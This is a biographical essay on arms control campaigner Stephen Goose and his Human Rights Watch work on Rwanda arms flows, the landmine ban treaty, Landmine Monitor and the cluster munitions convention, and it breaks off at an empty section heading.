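# Stephen Goose: A Career in Arms Control and Weapons Bans

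## From defence analysis in Washington to the Human Rights Watch Arms Project

Stephen D. Goose is an American arms control analyst and campaigner. Since 1993 he has worked for Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses around the world, and he ran its arms division for more than two decades. He took part in the campaigns that led to international bans on blinding laser weapons, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The list below draws on Human Rights Watch's biography of him, *Stephen Goose*, and on documents from the time.

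- Before 1993: staff member in the US Congress; researcher at the Center for Defense Information
- 1993: joins Human Rights Watch; Washington director of its Arms Project by December
- By September 2000: program director of the Arms Division, as the Arms Project had by then become
- 2002 to April 2024: executive director of the Arms Division
- Since 2024: arms campaigns director of the merged Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division

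### The legal background

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, require every side to distinguish civilians from fighters. They prohibit direct attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not aimed at a particular military target or uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot confine to one. Both prohibitions are in Article 51 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Governments wrote that protocol for wars between states, but *Arming Rwanda* (1994), a Human Rights Watch report that Goose edited, treated Article 51 as a statement of customary law that also binds the parties to civil wars.

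The same body of law forbids the use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. But these rules cover only use, so a government can obey all of them and still make, store and export a weapon that its customers will use unlawfully. Eliminating the weapon itself requires a separate treaty.

In the early 1990s the obvious forum for a weapons ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Governments attach protocols to it, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as landmines or incendiary weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule or weaken it. At a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 they agreed on a protocol against blinding lasers. The 1996 edition of Human Rights Watch's *The Arms Project*, a yearly account of the unit's work, reported that a loophole in the protocol exempted an entire category of laser weapons.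 The same conference deadlocked over even modest changes on landmines.

Humanitarian disarmament means banning or restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people. Cold War arms control aimed to keep a military balance between states, so its negotiators counted missiles and tanks and had little concern for weapons that maimed farmers without upsetting that balance. Goose began among people who studied defence budgets and arms control, and came to humanitarian disarmament through a human rights organisation.

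### Washington before 1993

Goose earned a bachelor's degree in history at Vanderbilt University and a master's in international relations at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. Human Rights Watch's biography covers his early career in one line, and Landmine Monitor's *Stephen Goose* adds only that he was a "senior researcher" at the Center for Defense Information. Neither biography includes the dates of that job or of his work for a member of Congress, the member's name, or a list of what he wrote.

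The centre's mission statement, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Center for Defense Information*, committed it to independent research on military affairs and ruled out money from the government or the defence industry. In an issue of its bulletin, The Defense Monitor, on the 1985 military budget, the writers blamed Pentagon waste on the way the department did business and warned that arms control treaties might collapse. Conservatives regarded the centre as partisan, and the Heritage Foundation devoted an entire paper to it, *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1*.

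Goose probably contributed a chapter to *Low-Intensity Warfare*, a 1988 essay collection critical of US military policy. Kirkus Reviews listed a Stephen Goose among the contributors in its review. That contributor's chapter covered the forces and weapons that the United States maintained for small wars and counterinsurgency, a subject that fits Goose's work at the time.

### What the Arms Project was for

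Human Rights Watch set up the Arms Project in September 1992 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. At first it consisted of a director, Kenneth Anderson, and one associate. According to the 1993 edition of Human Rights Watch's *The Arms Project*, its purpose was to monitor and prevent transfers of weapons to governments or groups that systematically committed gross violations of human rights or the laws of war. The project was "not a disarmament organization", and it had no concern with security, stability or peace as such.

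Because of that restriction, people whose expertise lay in documenting massacres and torture could oppose a sale without judging its effect on regional stability. The restriction also meant that the project did not oppose most of the world's arms trade, since it had no grounds to object to a sale to a government with a decent human rights record.

Goose arrived during the project's first full year. On 16 December 1993 he discussed landmines on the American radio programme Fresh Air. The listing for the episode, *The Danger of Land Mines* (1993), identifies him as the project's Washington director. By then the staff had grown to six.

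Arms researchers mostly read government documents, which covered tanks, warships and aircraft but had little on rifles, grenades or mines. So the Arms Project started where a weapon was being misused and traced it back to its supplier, as the organisation explained in the next edition of Human Rights Watch's *The Arms Project*. It then published the supplier's name. In its first year it sent researchers to more than a dozen countries, including Angola, India, Georgia and Rwanda.

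### Arming Rwanda

In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel force of mostly Tutsi refugees, invaded Rwanda from Uganda to overthrow the Hutu-led government of President Juvénal Habyarimana. By the time the two sides signed a peace agreement in August 1993, the government's army had grown from 5,000 men to at least 30,000.

Frank Smyth, a journalist working as a consultant to the Arms Project, spent part of May and June 1993 in Rwanda and Uganda finding out who had armed both sides. He wrote the report, which Goose edited and Human Rights Watch published in January 1994. Alison Des Forges, an adviser to the organisation's Africa division, contributed material from a human rights inquiry earlier in 1993. A weapons specialist identified arms from photographs and invoices, and a New York lawyer went through the contracts.

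The evidence was strongest on Egypt. The Arms Project obtained a secret contract of March 1992 under which Egypt sold Rwanda $6 million worth of arms, including 70 mortars, six long-range artillery guns, 2,000 antipersonnel mines and more than three million rounds of ammunition. Rwanda was to pay $1 million in cash, 615 tons of tea worth another $1 million, and the rest in instalments until 1996. Rwanda's defence minister, James Gasana, confirmed the deal in an interview. The contract required a bank guarantee. The project had only an unsigned form, but Rwandan officials who would not be named said that Crédit Lyonnais, a French state-owned bank, had given the guarantee. Human Rights Watch said it believed them but lacked final documentary confirmation.

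In October 1992 Armscor, South Africa's state arms corporation, invoiced the Rwandan defence ministry for $5.9 million worth of mortars, grenade launchers, grenades and ammunition. The Arms Project also had photographs from an RPF training camp it was allowed to inspect, where the guerrillas had South African rifles and machine guns that they said they had captured from the Rwandan army. The purchase went against a 1984 UN Security Council resolution that requested, but did not require, states not to buy South African arms.

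France did not dispute that it had sold Rwanda mortars, artillery, armoured cars and helicopters, but kept the value and quantities secret. It had also sent as many as 680 soldiers, officially to protect French residents. Diplomats told the Arms Project that these troops had given the Rwandan army artillery support.

Uganda was the rebels' main supplier, and the evidence against it was mostly testimony. A senior Ugandan officer said that his army had supplied the RPF throughout the war. Rwandan forces had captured a rebel truck containing a Ugandan military police order, dated 15 months before the capture, which stated that the vehicle was on special duties. Uganda denied everything, and Human Rights Watch printed the denial as an appendix. The organisation judged the evidence of direct support credible, but found no evidence that Uganda commanded the rebels.

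These deals were small by the standards of the arms trade but enormous for Rwanda, which had imported only $5 million worth of arms from 1981 to 1988, according to US government figures.

The most ominous find was a secret 1991 document in which a Rwandan official proposed arming civilians with one gun for every ten households, beginning with 1,760 guns in four districts. The report's text and its list of appendices disagree about the document's sender and exact date. The head of the secret police told the Arms Project that up to 500 rifles had already gone to local authorities. Smyth wrote that crowds and militias had so far killed mostly with machetes and spears, and that it was frightening to think what they might do with assault rifles.

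Human Rights Watch recommended a moratorium of at least one year on lethal military aid and sales to either side, and full disclosure by the suppliers. It also wanted UN peacekeepers to monitor abuses and arms deliveries, and both armies to destroy their surplus weapons. In keeping with the project's founding principle, it accepted that France and Egypt had a right to sell arms but asked them to make sales depend on the buyer's conduct. The report has a chapter on landmines but does not recommend banning them, although the Arms Project was already campaigning for a ban.

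The genocide began in April 1994, three months after publication. Human Rights Watch claimed in the 1995 edition of *The Arms Project* that the report had put "tremendous pressures" on the suppliers and had become a primary source for journalists once the killing started. It did not name any supplier that had stopped deliveries as a result.

### The article in *Foreign Affairs*

Later in 1994, Goose and Smyth developed the findings into a general argument in *Arming Genocide in Rwanda*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that small arms and light weapons cause most deaths in modern wars, while governments and analysts focus on nuclear arms and major weapons systems. Their best evidence was the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states voluntarily report their imports and exports in seven categories of heavy weapon. The register's only entry on Rwanda for 1992 was the six Egyptian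 artillery guns. Everything else in that year's two big contracts fell outside its categories.

They proposed adding small arms and light weapons to the register and eventually requiring governments to disclose their transfers, rather than just asking them to. They also wanted the US government to resume the detailed annual report on its small arms exports that it had dropped in the early 1980s. They cited Congress's 1992 moratorium on antipersonnel mine exports as a model for restricting a light weapon. About a dozen countries had since adopted their own bans on exporting these mines.

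Goose and Smyth knew that private dealers would evade any register, that arms embargoes had always leaked, and that some sellers would fear losing customers to competitors. They conceded that transparency was not the same as control and called it a starting point. Rwanda itself was a harder problem for their argument. They suggested that the outcome there might have been different if more had been known about the arms flows in time. But Smyth's report had revealed a good deal by January, and the suppliers still had not fully disclosed their dealings when the article came out. The best reply is that the weapons had already arrived by January, and they wrote that for Rwanda the scrutiny "came too late". They acknowledged that a register with annual entries, filed after the year's end, would also have been late.

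The article's facts about Rwanda came largely from Smyth's fieldwork. The proposal about the register came from the Arms Project, which had studied the question in 1993, and the January report contains the same recommendation. It is unclear who drafted which passages. Unlike the report, the article presents the French bank's guarantee as fact, though Human Rights Watch had said it could not fully document it.

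A second investigation had a more visible effect. In May 1995 the Arms Project reported that France, Zaire and others had supplied arms, or helped arms shipments get through, to the exiled forces that had carried out the Rwandan genocide. Within weeks the UN Security Council took up three of its recommendations. Zaire then refused to admit the military observers whom Human Rights Watch most wanted at its airports.

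### From the buyer's record to the weapon

Between 1993 and 1996 the Arms Project changed how it described itself. The 1996 edition omits the disclaimer about disarmament and adds to its opening paragraph the aim of eliminating weapons that are indiscriminate or cruel by nature, whoever possesses them. The organisation now placed the project between the human rights movement and the arms control community. It also claimed to contribute to regional peace and stability, which in 1993 it had put outside the project's concerns.

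The Arms Project supported a landmine ban from its first months. By the end of 1993 it also wanted to eliminate chemical and biological weapons, "without consideration of the human rights record" of the holder, though it still insisted that it was not a disarmament group. By 1996 weapons bans had gone from a special case to a central part of its work, and it wanted more types of weapon banned. In 1995 it used the US Freedom of Information Act to uncover at least ten American laser weapon programmes, and joined the Red Cross in pressing for the protocol adopted in Vienna.

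For a while the Arms Project combined the two approaches. When an American company planned to sell Turkey 493 cluster bombs, each scattering 202 bomblets, the project objected both to Turkey's record against the Kurds and to the bomb's indiscriminate nature. The sale fell through, and the organisation said its report was part of the reason.

Campaigning to ban a weapon is attractive for a staff of half a dozen because a ban covers every war, while opposing sales to abusive buyers takes a new investigation for each one. Support for banning landmines was also growing quickly, with the number of organisations endorsing a ban rising from under sixty to more than 350 in about a year. But the argument that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature applies to only a few weapons. It doesn't apply to rifles, because a soldier can aim one at another soldier, yet rifles and other small arms were the weapons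 the project's own researchers most often found in the hands of abusers.

It is hard to say how far Goose drove this change, because he was not yet in charge. Anderson was still director when the Rwanda report appeared. By 1999 the unit had become the Arms Division and Joost Hiltermann was its executive director, according to the credits of a report by the military analyst William Arkin. Goose was program director by 7 September 2000, when he spoke about landmines at an event held in Washington by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a foreign policy research institute. He took over the division in 2002.

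## The landmine treaty and the monitoring of compliance

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or disturbs it, and it can stay live for decades. Jerry White, an American student hiking in the Golan Heights in 1984, lost a foot to a mine that Syrian soldiers had laid in 1967. He told the story in *Framework for a Mine-Free World* (1999), an issue of the journal of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In the 1990s campaigners estimated that mines killed or maimed about 26,000 people worldwide each year.

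Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992: Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, an American activist whom the veterans' group had hired, became the coordinator. The campaign had no central office. Williams (1999) explained in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that each member group had to find its own way of contributing, and that by 1999 there were more than 1,200 of them.

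Goose joined Human Rights Watch in 1993, the year after the ICBL began, but some introductions call him a co-founder of the campaign. The listing for the Chicago radio station WBEZ's recording *Reclaiming the Meaning of Peace* credits the founding to "he and Human Rights Watch". Human Rights Watch's *Mines terrestres* (2026) gives that credit to the organisation and not to Goose, which fits the dates.

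### Leaving the consensus talks

The CCW already had a protocol that restricted the use of landmines but did not ban them. The campaigners first tried to strengthen it. At the Vienna conference in 1995, they brought petitions with 1.7 million signatures, and mine survivors addressed the delegates. The review ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with new restrictions, including one on mines that are hard to detect, but no ban. Williams thought the process had weakened the convention.

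Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998* (1998) blamed the consensus rule, which had let China, Russia, India and Pakistan hold everyone else to their position. The campaigners and a few governments decided that the willing states would write a complete ban without waiting for everyone to agree, and then press the others to join.

The drawback was that the states with the most mines could stay away, and neither China nor Russia took part in the negotiations. Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's later reporting project, estimated in 1999 that China had 110 million antipersonnel mines and Russia 60 to 70 million, out of more than 250 million in the world's arsenals.

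Australia, Russia and the United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a UN negotiating body in Geneva, because they said it had the expertise to design inspections. It too worked by consensus, and its members could not even agree to begin negotiations. Trevor Findlay, who ran a research group on treaty verification in London, wrote in the UNIDIR issue that these governments were among the most sceptical that anyone could verify a ban. Others therefore suspected them of hoping that the ban would fail in Geneva.

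### From Ottawa to Oslo

In the spring of 1996 the ICBL held a series of meetings in Geneva with governments that favoured a ban. Some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the issue to weaken it. At the third meeting, on the day the CCW review ended, Canada offered to host a conference.

Fifty states took part in the Ottawa meeting from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 sent observers. The participants agreed to a declaration in favour of a ban as soon as possible. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Even governments that supported a ban were horrified, according to Williams, but they had just endorsed one, so it was awkward to refuse. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council supported his plan at the time.

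Governments chose whether to take part, and the rules allowed decisions by majority vote, as Kenneth Rutherford noted in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*. Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty and presented it in Vienna in February 1997. Germany hosted a meeting in April, and 154 states attended another in Brussels in June.

Verification was the most difficult subject in the first half of the year. Austria's first draft had no provisions for it. A second draft allowed any member to request an inspection on another's territory, which a board of experts would have to approve. Germany wanted firm measures, Mexico wanted none and Canada was in between. The third draft replaced inspections with "fact-finding missions", which a meeting of the member states would have to approve. Many campaign groups were willing to give up strict verification to get a treaty quickly.

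The historian John English, a former Canadian special ambassador for landmines, covers these meetings in a volume from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2019). He describes Williams attacking the French position in Ottawa and quotes Goose and Williams on how trust grew between campaigners and governments. But he does not record what Goose did in Vienna, Geneva or Ottawa.

The evidence is better for the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997. A photograph shows Goose, Williams and Mary Wareham, a fellow campaigner who joined Human Rights Watch the next year, working on responses to the draft treaty. As an official observer, the ICBL could speak in the debates, but governments decided the text. Human Rights Watch claimed that the coalition had access to all deliberations and played a critical part in the drafting. A political scientist quoted by Collins (1998), in *The Ottawa Process*,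 agreed about the drafting but noted that campaigners had to wait in the hallways during some expert meetings.

No one has published a list of the clauses Goose worked on, but the ICBL's position on the definition of an antipersonnel mine is on record, and the outcome shows the extent of its influence. The ICBL wanted the treaty to define an antipersonnel mine by its effect rather than its designers' intent, so that the ban would also cover anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tries to move it. Governments kept an exemption for these anti-vehicle mines in the text, but stated for the diplomatic record that the ban covered any that an innocent, unintentional act could set off. Two years later, Goose and Wareham were still asking governments to say which fuses that ruled out.

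The United States joined the talks only in Oslo, and it asked for two main exceptions:

- permission to keep using antipersonnel mines in South Korea, as a defence against an invasion from the North
- permission to lay separate antipersonnel mines around its anti-tank mines, to stop enemy soldiers from removing them

It also wanted stronger verification. Findlay reported that the conference accepted some of its verification proposals but rejected all the demands that Washington had called non-negotiable.

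The outcome was less certain than it looks now. Axworthy had spoken of "transitional measures" for Korea, and in the final hours Canada supported giving the Americans more time. Mines Action Canada, the country's coalition of campaign groups, accused the government of selling out in a press release. Some campaigners had already booed Axworthy as he arrived to speak.

The ICBL's slogan was "no exceptions", but the final treaty has several. Besides the anti-handling devices, governments may keep a small number of mines for training and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The campaigners could accept these exceptions because they applied equally to every member. An exception for Korea would have been different, because any state with a hostile neighbour could have asked for the same. Finland, for example, was already worried about giving up mines on its border with Russia. But refusing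 the Korea exception made it harder to get the United States to sign, and Patrick Leahy, the US senator who had led the fight against mines in Congress, warned that there would never be a worldwide ban until it did.

The conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997. Another photograph from Oslo shows Goose and four colleagues giving the chairman, the South African ambassador Jackie Selebi, a T-shirt signed by mine survivors and deminers. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear their land, with extensions for the most heavily mined countries. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999.

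Between the Oslo conference and the signing of the treaty, the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the 1997 Peace Prize jointly to the ICBL and Jody Williams (Peristerakis, 2019, *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines*). Goose was a leading member of the coalition but is not a laureate himself, although the WBEZ headline bills him and Williams as "Nobel Peace Prize Laureates".

### Landmine Monitor

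The Mine Ban Treaty does not contain the word "verification" and has no permanent inspectors. Each government reports to the UN once a year on its stockpiles, minefields and progress in destroying mines, and UN officials pass the reports on without checking them.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request clarification, and the other must respond within 28 days. If the response is unsatisfactory, the first member can propose a special meeting, which is held if a third of the members agree. A majority at that meeting can send up to nine experts to investigate. Findlay pointed out that the steps leading to the special meeting could take four weeks, enough time to hide the evidence. Only governments can start the procedure, and he expected that they would rarely do so because any request would look like an accusation. Still, he thought it would be ungracious to condemn the treaty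 for this, because holding out for strict inspections would have led to more deaths.

Campaigners created Landmine Monitor to address a weakness that many of them had been willing to accept. In June 1998, the ICBL agreed to set it up. That September, 150 campaigners met in Dublin to study how other groups monitored human rights, environmental agreements and the peace accord in Northern Ireland. They found no system they could copy whole, but borrowed the idea of a reporting network, a shared database and an annual report.

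Goose and Wareham described how the monitoring worked in the UNIDIR issue. More than eighty researchers, including campaigners, journalists and academics, collected public information in over a hundred countries, and most of them worked in the country where they lived. A core group of five organisations ran the project: Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Norwegian People's Aid, the Kenya Coalition Against Landmines and Mines Action Canada. The first report came out in May 1999, timed for the first meeting of the treaty's members. It ran to 1,100 pages and covered every country, whether or not it had signed the treaty. For the second edition, the network grew to 115 organisations and individuals in 95 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

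Human Rights Watch states in *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) that it provides research and editing for the project. From the second edition, the project also planned to analyse the reports that governments file under the treaty. To check its findings, it invites governments to send corrections, and its editors separate probable cases from rumours. In 1999 they reported that mines had probably been laid in thirteen recent conflicts, and separately listed Congo, Eritrea and Sudan as subjects of frequent but unconfirmed allegations. Goose and Wareham reported that Senegal and Turkey denied the findings about them. The researchers have no right to enter military bases, however, and can easily miss secret stockpiles or small shipments.

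The most awkward finding in the first report was that Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had used mines after signing the treaty but before it had taken effect for any of them. Goose and Wareham argued that the three states had still broken their obligations, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose. Official bodies find it hard to name governments in this way, and Findlay thought that the Monitor's ability to do so was one of its main advantages. He also noticed a conflict of interest, since the Monitor's money came from a small group of Western governments that belonged to the treaty, and it might one day have to accuse one of them. He recommended an independent trust fund.

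The report also found that the number of countries producing antipersonnel mines had dropped from 54 to 16. That was a cautious count, since it included the United States, which had made none for two years but had not formally given up production.

Accounts from the time support calling Goose one of several creators of Landmine Monitor, though his biographies call him the creator. Landmine Monitor's own history names the ICBL and no individual. In 1999 Goose and Wareham wrote that the ICBL had created it after months of discussion and that the core group had developed it. Wareham then coordinated the project until 2006. Goose may still have had the original idea, and Human Rights Watch, which published the first report, was clearly central to the work.

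### Arguing for the treaty in public

By March 1999 Goose chaired the ICBL's Treaty Working Group. That month he released a paper in Geneva on the Conference on Disarmament, where some governments wanted to negotiate a ban only on transferring mines. The ICBL opposed the idea because such a ban would cover little, since the trade had almost stopped, and would give governments outside the Mine Ban Treaty a respectable alternative to joining it.

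He and Wareham also challenged America's allies. The United States stored mines in at least seven countries that had signed the treaty, and it was trying to persuade them that this was allowed. The ICBL replied that storing the mines there certainly violated the spirit of the treaty and probably the letter. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain had protected their soldiers from prosecution if they fought beside American troops who used mines. Goose and Wareham acknowledged that the four governments meant no harm, but objected that these provisions could imply acceptance of the weapon. They wanted the allies to insist that no one use mines in joint operations.

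His best-known target was the US government. In 1998 the Clinton administration promised to sign the treaty in 2006 if it could find alternatives to mines. George W. Bush dropped that goal. In November 2009, days before a major conference on the treaty, a State Department spokesman told reporters that the Obama administration had reviewed the policy and would keep it. He said signing would prevent the country from meeting its defence needs and its commitments to allies.

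Goose responded in a Democracy Now! interview, *Ahead of Key Global Conference, US Announces Continued Rejection of Land Mine Ban*. He called the decision appalling and the process "a stealth review", because officials had not announced it or consulted allies, outside experts or interested members of Congress such as Leahy. He thought the administration had simply let the Pentagon decide.

He mainly argued that the United States already behaved almost like a member. It had last used antipersonnel mines in 1991, exported them in 1992 and produced them in 1997. It had not used them in Iraq or Afghanistan, both of which had joined the treaty. So it was accepting most of the constraints of membership without getting any of the diplomatic benefit.

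The argument is a good one on use and production, but Goose overstated it when he said that the United States was "basically in compliance". The treaty also bans stockpiles, and Landmine Monitor had counted 11 million American mines in 1999. He also did not discuss Korea in the interview, although the commitment there had kept Clinton from signing. A general could answer that the United States had not needed mines since 1991 because it had not fought the kind of war it kept them for.

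Goose also said that the campaign had been "doing just fine" without the United States, Russia or China. He argued that the stigma against mines was so strong that it restrained even governments outside the treaty, and in recent years only Myanmar's had made significant use of mines.

### The power of the campaigners

One of the sharpest critics of the treaty process was Kenneth Anderson, who had been the first director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Project. In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, Anderson (2000) rejected the view of many lawyers and diplomats that the treaty was a democratic advance because campaign groups had helped to make international law "from below". He doubted that "international civil society" existed in any democratic sense, and he argued that democracy has to be local and cannot work at a global level. He wrote that the treaty process had instead strengthened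 an international elite at the expense of democratic politics at home.

Other scholars had similar doubts. The Canadians Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver asked, "Who elected the NGOs?" J. Marshall Beier questioned whether the ICBL could claim to speak for global civil society, given how little was heard from many of the places with the most mines.

Goose and Williams, by contrast, thought a few powerful governments with a veto were a greater threat to the public will than campaigners at the negotiations. In a 1998 essay quoted by Collins, they wrote that in Oslo the treaty had not been "held hostage to rule by consensus". Williams added that campaigners' presence made it harder for diplomats to bargain the ban away. In 2008 she, Goose and Wareham edited a book on the experience, *Banning Landmines*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "citizen diplomacy".

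This is a good defence of leaving the consensus talks, but it does not answer Anderson's question about whom the campaigners represented. A more direct reply is that they did not need to represent anyone, because they had no vote. Governments wrote the final text, and each then decided at home whether to ratify it. Max Cameron, a political scientist, similarly argued that campaigners made foreign policy more democratic by exposing it to publicity rather than by taking part in it. He also pointed out that Axworthy's challenge in Ottawa, the boldest step, had surprised the campaigners too.

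That reply works for the treaty only if campaigners claim no more than the influence of a well-organised interest group. Anderson's criticism still applies when they claim to speak for the world's people, as Williams did when she wrote that they stood for "the will of civil society".

### The treaty in 2026

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which are all on or near Russia's border, left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing regional security. Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this. Landmine Monitor has found that Russia uses mines widely in Ukraine and that Ukraine has used them too. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty, which now binds 162 states, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

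Findlay wrote that hardly anyone in the 1997 negotiations had worried about members going back to mines, because mines are defensive weapons and would be a minor matter next to an invasion. But Russia's neighbours left the treaty because of the prospect of an invasion.

Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives, the highest number since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that at least 1,955 of them died. The European withdrawals explain little of this, since half the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891), where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and Syria (1,602), where refugees are returning to mined land. The total is more fairly compared with 2008, when the ICBL recorded over 1,200 deaths and nearly 4,000 injuries, than with the 1990s, for which the figure of 26,000 a year was an estimate and not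 a count.

Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

News coverage of the 2026 report quotes one of its co-authors, Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, but includes no comment from Goose on the withdrawals or Ukraine. Goose's 2009 claim about the power of stigma looks weaker now. He could then name only one government making significant use of antipersonnel mines, while the 2026 report found new use by five: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

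## Directing the Arms Division and the campaign against cluster munitions

Much of Goose's work as director involved presenting researchers' findings from war zones to diplomats and military officers in Geneva. In September 2006 he briefed the CCW's military experts on cluster munitions, weeks after a war in Lebanon in which Israel had used them widely. His briefing, *Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2006), used the M26 rocket as an example. A volley of six scatters 3,864 submunitions, the small explosives that a cluster munition carries. The Pentagon reported that 5 to 23 percent of them fail to explode, so one volley can leave more than 800 live duds on the ground.

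Several governments thought better engineering would solve the problem of unexploded submunitions. Israel's M85 submunition had a self-destruct device and a claimed failure rate of one percent. Goose told the experts that nearly 700 M85 duds had turned up in Lebanon in the first two weeks after the ceasefire. He did not say how many M85s Israel had fired, so the count was weaker evidence than he implied, but a fuller study the next year supported him.

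The division also did legal work. Human Rights Watch (2008) reminded CCW members that it had offered them its own draft protocol on cluster munitions. Common Dreams (2009) named Goose as final editor of a report on the campaign's results.

Goose also helped lead the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), which campaigners formed in The Hague in November 2003. He was one of its three co-chairs, according to *U.S. Fails to Join Cluster Bomb Ban Treaty at UN* (2009), and by 2011 he was its chair.

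### The 2003 protocol

In 2003 the CCW's members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, munitions that remain dangerous after fighting ends. It requires whoever controls an area to clear it, and a government that fired munitions into an area it doesn't control to help where feasible. Human Rights Watch lists the protocol among the agreements in which Goose was "centrally involved".

Three years later, Goose told the CCW's experts that the protocol was not enough. It deals with duds of every kind once a war is over. It does not limit where an army may fire cluster munitions or how reliable they must be, and its advice on preventing duds is voluntary. Cluster munitions also kill during the attack, because they cover a wide area. Goose said that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq they caused more civilian casualties than any other weapon except small arms.

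Human Rights Watch wanted a new CCW protocol against "unreliable and inaccurate" submunitions and was not yet asking for a complete ban. But Goose said that nearly all existing types fitted that description, and that any government that disagreed should have to prove its case. The second point mattered more, and he repeated it throughout the negotiations.

### From Geneva to Dublin

In November 2006 about thirty CCW members supported negotiations on cluster munitions. China, Russia, Britain and the United States were the most notable opponents, and the proposal failed. In *Opening Remarks at Cluster Munition Coalition Press Conference, CCW Third Review Conference* (2006), Goose blamed "the tyranny of consensus". Norway had just offered to lead separate talks, as Canada had done for landmines ten years earlier.

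The disarmament researcher John Borrie followed these talks from one conference to the next in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008). In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments pledged that by the end of 2008 they would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain, France and Germany could agree because the pledge did not specify which munitions those were. Norway ran the process with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru.

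Many of the 68 states that met in Lima that May were developing countries, some with unexploded submunitions on their own land. These countries cared more about the harm the weapon caused than about its military uses. In December, 138 countries registered for a conference that Austria hosted in Vienna.

The draft for Vienna left out the words about unacceptable harm. It banned all cluster munitions and left blanks for any exclusions that governments could justify. Goose backed this approach in his *Statement to the Vienna Conference on Cluster Munitions* (2007). Norwegian researchers and a British bomb disposal expert also presented their study of the M85, based on Norwegian test data and surveys in Lebanon. Borrie thought it showed comprehensively that self-destruct devices did not make the weapon acceptable.

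Meanwhile, the CCW's member states had agreed to "negotiate a proposal" of their own. At the first session of these talks, in January 2008, a one-page draft definition of a cluster munition had 40 sets of square brackets around disputed wording.

In Wellington in February, a group of mostly American allies tried to write exceptions into the Norwegian-led draft. The chairman, Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to negotiate on the text before the final conference and put their proposals in a separate compendium. The CMC lobbied for "no changes to the text".

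That conference opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. The United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel did not attend (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2008). Some governments wanted a transition period during which they could keep using the banned weapons. Goose rejected this in his *Statement by the Cluster Munition Coalition, Opening Plenary* (2008), and so many delegations opposed it that the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, dropped the idea.

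Britain's delegation fought hard to keep a rocket used by British Apache helicopters. Retired generals had urged the government in a letter to The Times to give up its cluster munitions. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, overruled his negotiators. That day O'Ceallaigh presented a complete text and asked delegations to accept it as a package. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons. Members must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear their land within ten, and help victims.

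Goose spoke for the CMC at the opening, when delegates agreed on the text, and at the closing press conference. His employer calls him "instrumental" in the result. Borrie praises the CMC's leading specialists in the chamber but doesn't name them. The Arms Control Association gave its 2008 *Arms Control Person(s) of the Year* award to Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and his official Steffen Kongstad. Goose was the campaign's leading voice, but a few governments started and controlled the process.

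### Which weapons to exclude

In his opening speech, Goose argued that weapons should not be exempted just because they had self-destruct devices, a low claimed failure rate, fewer than ten submunitions, or sensors for finding individual targets. He accepted that a weapon combining several of these features might "in theory" be harmless enough, but warned against trusting technologies about which little was known.

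The conference settled on a combination of criteria. Under Article 2(c), a weapon falls outside the ban if it has fewer than ten submunitions, and each of them exceeds a minimum weight, finds and attacks a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. This exempted two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS. Some campaigners complained that their negotiators had given away too much, though Borrie considered the complaint unfounded.

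Goose defended the result in his *Statement by the Cluster Munition Coalition, Committee of the Whole* (2008). He said the exempted weapons did not count as cluster munitions because they "cannot have" the wide-area effect or leave the many duds that made cluster munitions objectionable. He spoke more confidently than in his opening speech but cited no new evidence. The distinction is defensible, since a shell with two guided submunitions differs greatly from a rocket with 644 unguided ones. But his claim that the convention made no exceptions for particular countries' weapons was generous to Germany, France and Sweden.

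### Fighting beside allies

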